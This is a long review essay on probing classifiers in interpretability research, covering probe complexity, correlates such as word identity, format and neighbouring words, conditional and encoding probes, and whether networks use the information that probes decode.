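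The curves show the problem with choosing probes only for their simplicity. With very simple probes, one-hot vectors did best on part of speech, because these probes can use little more than the word's identity, which one-hot vectors encode directly. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues blamed the task, because looking up each word's usual tag gave 86 per cent accuracy in English. On full dependency parsing, where the probe has to recover the structure of a whole sentence, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. Marathi was an exception, with fastText slightly ahead of BERT.

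With a Pareto curve, researchers don't have to pick an arbitrary probe size, but they still have to choose how to measure complexity. The curve also doesn't show which of its points matters for the network, since the network's later layers extract information in their own particular way.

### From easy to read to read

The best argument that networks use easily extracted information comes from the architecture of transformers. Attention modules and perceptrons both begin by multiplying the residual stream by matrices of learned weights. If a linear probe recovers a property by computing w·h, a unit of the next perceptron with the same weights would compute the same score in a single step, apart from the rescaling that most models apply first.

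This argument is correct about what the next layer could do with suitable weights. But training has already fixed the weights, and they may not pick out the direction w. In the two-unit network described earlier, a linear probe recovers x₂ perfectly, but the next layer multiplies it by zero.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that, to measure how much a component could extract from activations, a probe should have exactly the same form as that component. To measure how much an attention head could learn about sentence structure, they built a probe that computes attention weights as a head does, but with its own trainable matrices. It scores the link from one word to another as (K rᵢ)·(Q rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the words' activations and K and Q are the matrices, and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1. The probe assigns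 each grammatical tree a probability proportional to the product of the weights along its links.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence carries on average 31.2 bits about its tree. Their probe could extract 28.0 of them from BERT's seventh layer, and far less from an untrained network of the same design. When they put the weights of BERT's own attention heads into the same formula, no head produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. BERT may still use syntax, with different heads each following a few kinds of grammatical link. They leave the question open and treat what a component could extract as an upper limit on what it uses. The 28.0 bits is only an estimate of that limit, because training may not find the best possible probe.

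Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, consider features that can be recovered through one of a transformer's linear connections, such as the matrix W that turns the final activation h into scores for the next token. Suppose a weighted sum of those scores, with weights φ, gives the value of a feature. The value is then φ·(Wh), which equals w·h, where the direction w = Wᵀφ is the same in every context. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, the difference between their activations is perpendicular to w.

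If networks pass information through linear connections, this explains why linear probes so often succeed, but it does not show that the network uses whatever a linear probe finds. The theorem requires only that a suitable φ exist, so that someone could compute the combination, not that any part of the network does. Since a model's vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in its activations, a suitable φ exists for practically any direction w.

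An experiment in the same paper shows that a network can also use information that a linear probe fails to extract. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at 97, and replaced its final linear layer with a nonlinear one. The network got about 95 per cent of held-out problems right, but a linear probe on the activations feeding that last layer got only about 20 per cent. With other random starting points, the network sometimes arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded too.

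The perceptrons inside ordinary transformers compute nonlinear functions of activations, much as nonlinear probes do. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are units that are each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and s is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then s(h₁ + h₂) − 2s(h₁ + h₂ − 1) equals 1 when exactly one unit is on, and 0 otherwise. A perceptron can compute this even though its first step is linear, but no linear probe can recover from h₁ and h₂ whether exactly one unit is on.

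### Does ease predict behaviour?

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a language model, after further training on a task, often relies on a superficial clue when its activations also encode the feature that determines the right answer. They hypothesized that a model is more likely to use a feature if a probe can easily extract it before the further training and if the new training data strongly link it to the right answer. Their experiments supported this, as models tended to rely on a superficial clue when it was the easier feature to extract and the training data contained little evidence against it.

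*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same approach to models trained by reward. It measured how easy the real feature was to extract by having a probe separate texts containing only the clue from texts containing both, so that only the real feature differed. In the sentiment tasks, the ratio of the clue's description length to the real feature's ranged from 0.19 to 5.64, so the clue was far easier to extract than the real feature in some tasks and far harder in others. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly uses description length to predict which features a model will learn to rely on from a given amount of data, and finds that the predictions match the models' behaviour when a clue stops being reliable.

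These results are the best evidence that ease of extraction matters for behaviour, but they concern what a network comes to use during further training. Like training a probe, further training adjusts weights to make use of helpful information in the activations, so it is not surprising that both pick up the same features first. The network may or may not have used those features before the further training.

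Comparisons of finished networks are less favourable to probes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) measured how well probes could recover syntax trees from a range of language models, and how often the same models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. None of the three syntax probes was a statistically significant predictor of the models' overall grammatical performance. A control probe trained on a task unrelated to syntax correlated strongly with performance on irregular word forms, so a single correlation between a probe and a skill should be interpreted cautiously.

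Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that information can become easier to extract from a model even when the model relies on it less. They studied models that predict whether a second sentence follows from a first. Such models often predict that it does merely because every word of the second sentence appears in the first. On test cases where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, an ordinary model was right 38.9 per cent of the time, and a model trained to avoid the shortcut was right 74.0 per cent of the time. But a linear probe could detect the word overlap more easily in the model trained to avoid the shortcut. The online code for the probe's labels was 4.9 times shorter than a code that treats both labels as equally likely, compared with 3.2 times shorter for the ordinary model.

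One possible explanation is that a model has to recognise the shortcut to discount it. The resistant model would then still use the information about overlap, but to correct its answer instead of to choose it. The overlap might also have become easier to read as a side effect of the new training, without influencing the answer, and the probe's score would be the same in both cases.

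## Whether the probe has found the property or something that goes with it

A probe learns whatever predicts its labels, and the property that interests the researcher is rarely the only thing that does. Other properties that go along with it in the probe's data are called correlates. In the tense experiment of Conneau and colleagues, where the labels gave the tense of the main verb, a probe that perfectly identified only each sentence's prevailing tense would have scored 95.2 per cent, more than the actual probe did. It would have been wrong on all of the roughly 480 test sentences where the main verb has a different tense, but the overall score wouldn't show this pattern. Testing on held-out sentences from the same books wouldn't reveal it either, because the correlation holds there too.

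Some correlates are in the input, such as a particular word, the length of a text or a multiple-choice layout. The network computes others for a different purpose. In both cases, a researcher who suspects the correlate can usually find or write examples where it doesn't go with the property. The hardest case is a correlate that coincides with the property on all the available data, because no analysis of those data can separate the two.

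### Words the probe has seen before

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) checked whether a probe could rely on the simplest correlate of a property, the word itself. They examined 17 datasets for edge probing, a popular family of tests in which a probe classifies a word, a phrase or a pair of either from the network's activations. They counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label, which a probe could get right from memory. These made up 98 per cent of the test items in one part-of-speech dataset, 87 per cent in a dataset of named entities such as people and organisations, and 3 per cent in a dataset of relations between nouns.

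Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the memorisable test items and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. On the part-of-speech dataset, a linear probe lost 15 per cent of its accuracy on the trained network, ending at 81.6 per cent, and 72 per cent on the random one, ending at 17.4 per cent. The random network lost more in 11 of the 17 datasets. They concluded that memorisable items largely explain why random networks often seem to do nearly as well as trained ones.

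The filter removes one correlate but leaves others. The remaining words were either absent from the probe's training data or appeared there with several labels. Most of them were in BERT's pretraining data, however, and trained BERT gives similar vectors to similar words, while random BERT does not. Some of the new gap may therefore reflect what BERT learned about individual words rather than what it computes from the sentence.

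### Nonsense sentences

Grammar and meaning are hard to separate in ordinary text. A probe that links "dog" to "barks" may have detected that "dog" is the verb's subject, or only that the two words are related in meaning. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They made these by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical form, wherever one was available. The original sentences had known grammatical trees, which the replacements didn't change, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done as well on the Jabberwocky sentences as on ordinary ones.

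One probe predicted which words are linked in the tree. Its score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On BERT, the probe still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only fixed word vectors and word positions. The other, the structural probe, predicts how many steps apart two words are in the tree and is scored by its rank correlation with the true distances. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and always gives the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell slightly below an even cruder baseline that links each word to the next.

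Such baselines do well partly because the task uses a simplified version of syntax, in which the links between words have no direction or label. A sentence of n words then has nⁿ⁻² possible trees, which is only 125 for five words. With directions and 36 kinds of link, a five-word sentence has over a billion.

The lower scores show that the probes had relied partly on meaning, but not that the models lack syntax, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no such conclusion. The probes may have done worse because they were trained only on meaningful sentences, or because the models analyse invented words less well than real ones. In general, if a probe still succeeds when the property occurs without its usual correlate, that is good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on the correlate, but a failure has several possible explanations.

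Word order is another correlate of syntax, since linked words are often next to each other. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested structural probes on sentences that varied the distance between a subject and its verb. A distance of three words cut accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". They still did far better than a baseline that uses distance alone. How predictable a word was to the model had little effect on the probes' accuracy, which makes it less likely that the Jabberwocky scores fell merely because the words were unexpected. This doesn't rule out that explanation, because even an improbable real word is more familiar to a model than an invented one.

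### Neighbouring words

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them, so its vector for one word may well carry information about the neighbours. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much by training a probe with one small hidden layer to identify a nearby word, out of 8,282 candidates, from the vector of a single word. At the best layer for each task, the probe identified the next word correctly 62.3 per cent of the time and the previous word 51.2 per cent. For words two and three steps away, the figures were 24.2 and 14.7 per cent. When given BERT's input vectors, which contain no context, the probe was right only 6 to 12 per cent of the time.

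A probe that can identify the neighbouring words from an activation might predict parts of speech or grammatical links from those words alone. If the previous word is "the", for instance, the current one is probably a noun or an adjective. Kunz and Kuhlmann called the idea that a probe uses nothing except the identities of neighbouring words the "context-only hypothesis", and argued that none of the usual baselines can reject it. Fixed word vectors contain no information about neighbouring words, and control tasks with random labels test only memorisation. A network with random layers does mix in the context, but perhaps in a form that is harder for a probe to use than a trained network's.

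Limiting the number of training examples also left the question open. With up to 1,024 examples, a probe for the type of grammatical link did better on the input vectors than on layer 6, one of BERT's middle layers. If BERT encoded grammatical relations directly, the middle layers should have had their largest advantage when examples were few.

The experiments show that information about neighbouring words is available to a probe, but not that probes rely on it. Such reliance is most plausible for parts of speech, which often depend on the adjacent words. It is less plausible for links between distant words, because the vectors reveal little about exact words even three positions away. It is also less plausible for linear probes, which can add up clues from several neighbours but cannot respond to particular combinations of them.

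### A label that coincides with its source

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether the language model Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. They trained linear probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, using 250 problems for each kind of reasoning. The probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy.

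However, each kind came from its own benchmark, as is common in such studies, so the examples labelled "deductive" were exactly those from LogiQA. The benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and subject, and one has two answer options while the others have four. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove the part of each activation that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing, and they concluded that the separation had been entirely due to format.

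That conclusion is too strong. Subtracting what the benchmark predicts gives all three groups nearly the same average activation. Because each group also corresponds to one kind of reasoning, the subtraction would remove a real difference in reasoning as thoroughly as a difference in format. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal. The probe's perfect score and its later fall to chance are therefore no evidence either way about whether the model uses distinct kinds of reasoning. Better evidence came from the model's written reasoning, which resembled a description of the intended kind in only 42.5 per cent of cases, though the measure of resemblance was crude. To separate reasoning from format with a probe, researchers would need problems of all three kinds in the same format.

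### Matched datasets

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built a dataset of this sort to study whether a language model distinguishes tests from real use. Earlier probes had learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts, but these also differ in layout. Devbunova therefore included all four combinations of purpose and layout, using a second language model to rewrite user prompts as benchmark questions and taking the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark as conversational test items. The standard probe was trained only on examples from the first two rows of this table, while the paired probe was trained on examples from all four.

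| Prompts | Standard probe: labelled "evaluation" (%) | Paired probe: labelled "evaluation" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| User prompts | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The standard probe had learned to detect the benchmark's layout. It still labelled almost all user prompts as real use after they were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark template, so it was not relying on formal language.

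It is less clear what the paired probe had learned. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes it as recovering "a genuine context signal", but the probe may only have learned to recognise the source of the user prompts, whatever their layout. Its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, and the first line of a dialogue hardly looks like a test. Rewriting prompts can also add new correlates. Some rewritten prompts at first included an answer, and until Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe labelled only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

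Where matching is impractical, researchers can at least measure how well surface differences alone separate the two sets. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns whether a model's training data included benchmark questions, recommends comparing a probe with the strongest classifier that uses only those differences. If the probe does no better, its score is no evidence that it has found anything else. If it does better, the comparison rules out, as explanations, only the surface features that the classifier could use.

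### Conditioning on a baseline

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from a probe's score, but this can give a misleading result when the two contain different information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the baseline to the probe as well. If B is the baseline, such as a fixed vector for the word, and h is the activation, they train one probe on both and another on B alone, with zeros in place of h:

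conditional performance = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Suppose a property has two equally common values, and the word determines the value for 90 per cent of tokens but gives no information about it for the other 10 per cent. The word then carries 0.9 bits about the property. Suppose also that the activation encodes the value only for the ambiguous 10 per cent, so it carries 0.1 bits. Subtracting the word's information from the activation's gives −0.8 bits, as if the activation added nothing. Conditional probing gives +0.1 bits, which is the information the activation adds to the word.

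The method helps explain the earlier finding that ELMo's first layer gives better part-of-speech accuracy than its second. With plain subtraction, the first and second layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits above the word vectors. With conditioning, they scored 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between them came from information that the word vectors already supplied. Hewitt and colleagues also found that part-of-speech information beyond what the word itself provides persisted into much deeper layers of RoBERTa than plain subtraction had suggested.

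Conditioning controls only for what is in B, and only as far as the chosen kind of probe can use it. If B is a fixed word vector, conditioning doesn't control for neighbouring words, though a researcher could add their vectors to B to test the context-only hypothesis directly. The method also can't help when the correlate and the property coincide. If B already determines the label, the activation can't improve the prediction, whatever it encodes.

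### Predicting activations from properties

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turned the probe round. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activation from several properties at once. Its error is the unexplained variance,

UV = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where ĥ is the predicted activation and h̄ the average one. The contribution of a property is the rise in UV when the researchers leave that property out and fit the regression again. If a correlate can fully stand in for the missing property, UV does not rise.

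In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. These accuracies can't be compared because the tasks differ in difficulty. The encoding probe measures both properties on the same scale, and it showed that speech sounds contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did. After the model was trained further to recognise speakers, its top layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker by this measure, yet an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds better than the baseline. A property can therefore be decodable even when it accounts for a negligible part of the activation.

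Shen and colleagues also tested whether syntax is decodable only because it correlates with particular words. In BERT and the speech models, leaving out the syntactic properties raised UV even when word vectors stayed in, so words alone did not account for everything. But the syntactic properties included each word's position and the length of the sentence. Part of the "syntactic" contribution may be word order, since BERT receives positions as part of its input.

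A property's measured contribution also depends on how the researchers represent the property. Compressing the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 cut their measured contribution in wav2vec2 to about 57 per cent of its original size. So comparing one property across models is safer than ranking different properties within a model.

### Claims relative to a contrast

Infinitely many properties match the labels on every example in a finite dataset but differ on other inputs. Researchers can rule out the correlates they think of, one contrast at a time, but they cannot rule out all of them. A claim that a probe has found a property therefore holds only relative to the contrasts tested. For example, Devbunova's paired probe separates test items from user prompts drawn from particular sources, across two layouts. This does not establish whether it would do so for a new benchmark or for users who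 write like examiners.

A probe can seem to have found a property until it is tested on a new contrast. For example, a probe for truth trained on plain statements may fail on negated ones. Experiments that erase whatever a probe detects have the same problem, since they may remove correlates of the property along with the property itself.

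## What it means for a network to use information, and how it can carry information it does not use

The layers after the probed one may not use a property even if the probe can extract it easily and no known correlate explains the probe's success. A network uses the information that part of an activation carries about a property if changing that information, with the rest of the activation held fixed, would change the network's output through its ordinary processing.

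Whether a network uses a piece of information can depend on the task, the inputs and the place in the network. A model might use tense when it translates a sentence but not when it counts the words. It might also use tense only in sentences without a date, or at layer 5 but not at layer 20. A claim about use is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the inputs and the place in the network.

### Four small networks

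Variants of the two-unit network described earlier show what the definition requires. Every input and hidden unit is either 0 or 1, and in each variant a probe can recover the input that feeds h₂ without error.

| Network | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Idle copy | h₁ = x, h₂ = x | 3h₁ |
| Two working copies | h₁ = x, h₂ = x | 3 × the larger of h₁ and h₂ |
| Conditional reading | h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ | 3h₁h₂ |
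| Reversed reading | h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ | 3 − 3h₂ |

If h₂ holds an idle copy of the information about x in h₁, changing h₁ changes the output, but changing h₂ does not. The network uses the information in h₁ but not the copy in h₂. So even when a network uses x, it may not use the information about x that a probe found in a particular place.

A network can use two copies of the same information even when either would be enough. Suppose two units each copy an input x, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 3 if either unit is 1 and 0 otherwise. When x = 1, setting one unit to 0 leaves the output at 3 because the other unit is still 1. When x = 0, both units are already 0. A researcher who switched off one unit at a time would therefore see no effect on any input and might wrongly conclude that the network uses neither unit. Setting one unit to 1 when x = 0 would reveal that the network uses it,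 because the output rises from 0 to 3. But if there were three copies and the output followed the majority, changing a single unit would never affect the output. The researcher would have to change units in groups and look for the smallest group that affects the output, since a larger group may include units the network doesn't use.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares such cases of redundancy to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike. Both were causes, even though preventing only one would not have saved the house. Yetman points out that researchers can discover the redundancy by running a model on the same input as often as they like, with a different intervention each time.

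In the conditional network, the output depends entirely on h₂ when x₁ = 1 and is 0 when x₁ = 0, whatever h₂ contains. The network therefore uses the information in h₂, but setting h₂ to 1 is not enough to produce an output of 3. An experiment that included only inputs with x₁ = 0 would show no sign that the network uses h₂.

In the reversed network, suppose that x₂ = 1 means a sentence is in the past tense, and that the task is to output 3 for past and 0 for present. The output is always wrong, even though the unit always encodes the tense correctly. The network uses this information, since changing h₂ always changes the output, but removing it would reduce the error. Fixing h₂ at 0.5 gives an output of 1.5 every time, which lowers the squared error from 9 to 2.25. Using information therefore can't simply mean that performance would suffer without it.

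A less extreme misreading is probably more common. A network might use the past tense only to guess that a text comes from a novel. Changing the tense information would then change the output, but this would not show that the network tracks when events happened. To show that, a researcher would have to check that the output changes in the way a different tense calls for. Yetman makes a similar point: a map of Toronto does not guide someone who only uses it to soak up spilled milk.

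### Holding the rest fixed

The hard part of applying the definition is changing one piece of information and nothing else. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed a way to do this with probes. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode a property Z, so Harding uses a set of successful probes as stand-ins, restricted to forms of decoding that those layers could plausibly carry out. An intervention a on the activation h must make every such probe g less certain about Z,

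H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

where H is the entropy of the probe's predictions. It must also leave the predictions of probes for every other property Y almost unchanged:

KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0.

If the network's output on an input then gets worse, the network used the information about Z for that input.

The second condition prevents false positives. In Harding's example, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If a researcher removes the information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and the two verbs become about equally likely, this suggests that BERT used grammatical number, unless the intervention also scrambled the information about sentence structure. In that case, the probabilities may have changed because BERT could no longer identify which noun is the subject.

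Because no one can train probes for every other property, Harding suggests controlling for those that could plausibly help explain the output, making the smallest change that works, and comparing its effect with that of random changes of the same size. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention separates them, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activation represents.

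The reversed network shows two weaknesses in this test. First, removing the information improves the network's output instead of worsening it, so the information would count as unused under the test. We can fix this by requiring only that the output change. Second, a probe learns from the true labels, so it reads h₂ correctly, while the network reads it backwards. Probes can therefore be poor stand-ins for the later layers even when they are very accurate.

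### Training on a single tense

If a probe's accuracy depends on whether the network uses a property, the probe should do worse at finding a property the network never needs. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. From a large collection of sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a model choose among the three answers.

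They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on the same number of pairs drawn from the whole collection. They then froze the models and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict tense, using the sentences of Conneau and colleagues. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular and with pairs whose objects were all singular. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of the four kinds of sentence encoder, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its states. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

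| Property | Word vectors at the start | Property varied in training (%) | Property constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Tense | Random | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| Number of the subject | Pretrained | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the subject | Random | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Number of the object | Pretrained | 76.11 | 75.48 |
| Number of the object | Random | 63.89 | 63.77 |

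Holding tense constant lowered the accuracy of the tense probe by 0.14 points. With pretrained word vectors, probe accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points for any encoder and property. The models trained without variation did their own task at least as well as those trained with it. On past-tense test pairs, the encoder in the table was right 65.1 per cent of the time after training on past-tense pairs and 63.5 per cent after training on the mixture.

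The probe's accuracy on tense depended far more on the choice of word vectors than on whether the network needed tense. Starting from random vectors instead of pretrained ones reduced accuracy by about 19 points, so most of what the probe found must have come from pretraining the word vectors on other text. But with random vectors and constant tense, accuracy was still 13 points above chance. Random vectors still distinguish one word from another, so the probe may have learned which words tend to accompany each tense.

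Ravichander and colleagues did not control tense perfectly. They identified it with an automatic rule that agreed with the labels of Conneau and colleagues 89.4 per cent of the time, so some sentences in the past-tense data were probably in the present tense.

They avoided this problem in a second experiment with artificial data. Each example consisted of two strings of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether both began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, at a random position after the first letter. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. In other versions, c was correlated with a string's first letter or with the right answer, and the probe succeeded in those too.

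They then varied the network's hidden layer between 10 and 600 units. Smaller networks did the task equally well, but the probe detected c less accurately in them. A larger probe was not necessarily more accurate. This suggests that the probe's accuracy depended on the capacity of the network rather than that of the probe.

These experiments are strong evidence that a probe can score highly for a property the network does not need. However, Ravichander and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so the experiments do not show which information a network leaves unused. The models trained on mixed data may have used tense while the others did not, even though their probe scores were almost identical. Information that is useless in training may also still affect the output. A model trained only on past-tense sentences had no reason to learn to ignore the present tense, so its answers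 might well change if it were given a present-tense sentence.

### Brackets and the information needed to match them

Unused information is easier to identify when we know exactly what a task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict the type of the next closing bracket, a model needs to know only the most recent opening bracket that is still open. It doesn't need the depth, which is the number of brackets currently open (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example), or the distance between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting.

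The models had two layers with one attention head each and learned the task almost perfectly. In four harder versions, with up to 40 types of bracket and 18 levels of nesting, a linear probe on the last layer explained between 71 and 89 per cent of the variation in depth. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's depth direction from that layer, accuracy did not fall on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners.

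They also blocked the second-layer attention link from each closing position to the matching opening bracket. Accuracy fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link. The models therefore relied on looking up the matching bracket.

Distance was harder to decode than depth, with a correlation of 0.35 between the probe's predictions and the true values in the base model. Removing the eight directions that the distance probe relied on most, out of 64, lowered accuracy by 0.015, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.485. Removing directions at that layer could clearly reduce accuracy, and the probe's directions mattered less than most.

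The models may still have used depth or distance, because removing a probe's direction can have a small effect even when the model needs the property. The task is impossible without the identity of the matching bracket, which a probe recovered from the last layer with perfect accuracy. Yet removing the direction that probe found had a much smaller effect than blocking the attention link.

The location of the intervention also mattered. An attention head computes its weights from two vectors for each token, the query and the key. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from these vectors instead of from the last layer's output, attention to the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. The second layer's attention therefore seems to use the same directions that seem unused in its output. But they don't report the effect of removing random directions from the queries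 and keys, and they removed as many as 32 directions, so some of the fall may reflect the size of the change.

Whether a model counts as using depth also depends on the task. In these strings, only a closing bracket can follow once the nesting reaches its limit, and a string can end only when no bracket is open. Tracking depth should therefore help a model trained to predict every next symbol, but accuracy on distant matching brackets does not measure whether the model tracks depth.

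Sharma and colleagues found redundant copies like those in the small network above when they trained four models of the same design to make a verb agree with its subject. In three of them, blocking the link between verb and subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also passed some of the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the link in both layers.

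### Where idle information comes from

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and idle information causes none. Let the second hidden unit be h₂ = u·x₂ and the output y = 3h₁ + v·h₂, where u and v are weights and L is the error that training tries to reduce. The slope that tells training how to adjust u is

∂L/∂u = (∂L/∂y) · v · x₂.

If v is 0, the slope is 0 whatever the input, so training does not change u and the unit keeps copying x₂. v would move away from 0 only if x₂ helped to predict the remaining error. Some training methods shrink all weights a little at every step, which would slowly remove the copy.

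The most general source of unused information is the input itself. If Pimentel and colleagues are right that different sentences almost never share an activation, a network that doesn't use tense will still nearly always encode it in some form. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information forward by default.

Pretraining is another source of unused information. A language model learns to predict many kinds of text, and any particular task uses only a fraction of what it learned. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that probing a model that started from pretrained word vectors mixes the effects of the task that produced the vectors with those of the task under study.

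Information can also remain in the activations after the network has used it. This plausibly explains the bracket models, where the attention head seems to use certain directions that stay in the stream afterwards. Sometimes the network computes information too late to use it. Yetman cites research on Othello-GPT, a language model trained on records of the board game Othello, which found that late in a game the model often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board. At that stage of the game, almost every empty square is a legal move, so the model can choose a move without the board state.

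Finally, a network with spare capacity has less need to discard information. This fits the artificial-letter experiment, in which the irrelevant c was harder to detect in smaller networks.

A language model may carry information that it does not use to predict the next word but does use to predict a later one. Attention at later tokens can draw on the activation at an earlier token, so tense encoded there may help the model choose a verb twenty words later. A test that measures only the effect on the next word would miss this use.

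### Does representing require use?

When a probe for a property succeeds, researchers often say that the network "represents" that property. In machine learning, "representation" often means no more than "activation". In philosophy it usually implies more, though philosophers disagree about how much more.

On one traditional view, to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) says this view makes probes directly relevant to what a language model represents, and leaves "no special barrier" to models representing the world. The drawback is that information is everywhere, even in an untrained network. Its activations usually determine the input sentence, so on this view they would represent the sentence's tense, its grammar and anything else that follows from the text.

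Most accounts of representation require that a system use the information its internal states carry. The philosopher Nicholas Shea summarises a family of theories in which internal states represent something when they have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as correlation, and interact in processes that serve some task. Harding draws on this tradition to set out three criteria for a set of activations to represent a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property.

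Representations are supposed to explain a network's failures as well as its successes, so it matters that they can be wrong. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone suggests this is because BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. To test the explanation, a researcher would alter the activation until suitable probes classified the word as a noun, while leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gave the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word. If the activations carried no information about parts of speech, the failure would come from a missing representation rather than a mistaken one.

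Yetman proposes that an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it makes reliable behaviour related to the feature possible, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman takes no position on whether all four conditions are necessary, but uses the last to rule out unused information. For example, a street map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, yet it does not represent the ink to a driver, whose behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

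Yetman objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a single task. Owning a map of Toronto explains how someone can get from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman also objects that someone can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with a mostly inaccurate one. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and someone whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them.

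The second objection seems right, and the reversed network is an example of it. The first objection is more about how to define representation than how to test for it. An experiment supports claims about the tasks it covers, and a claim about the model in general needs evidence from several tasks. Harding also presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

Yetman holds that if a carefully chosen small probe can decode a feature, the much more complex network can use it. This is true in the sense that the network could learn to use the feature with further training. But the network as it stands may be unable to use a feature that a probe can decode, as the idle copy shows.

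### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brain imaging. They show people different images, record patterns of brain activity and train a classifier, usually a linear one, to tell from the activity which image a person saw. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) gives the name "decoder's dictum" to the principle that such decoding is strong evidence of what the activity represents, and argues that the principle is false.

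Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the case for the dictum as follows. If a group of neurons represents something, other parts of the brain must be able to decode it. A single neuron can respond to a weighted sum of its inputs, much as a linear classifier does. So information that a linear classifier can read is already in a format the brain can use. They reject this last step because a linear classifier, though it may resemble a neuron in form, is "informationally greedy". It will exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not any neuron responds to that difference.

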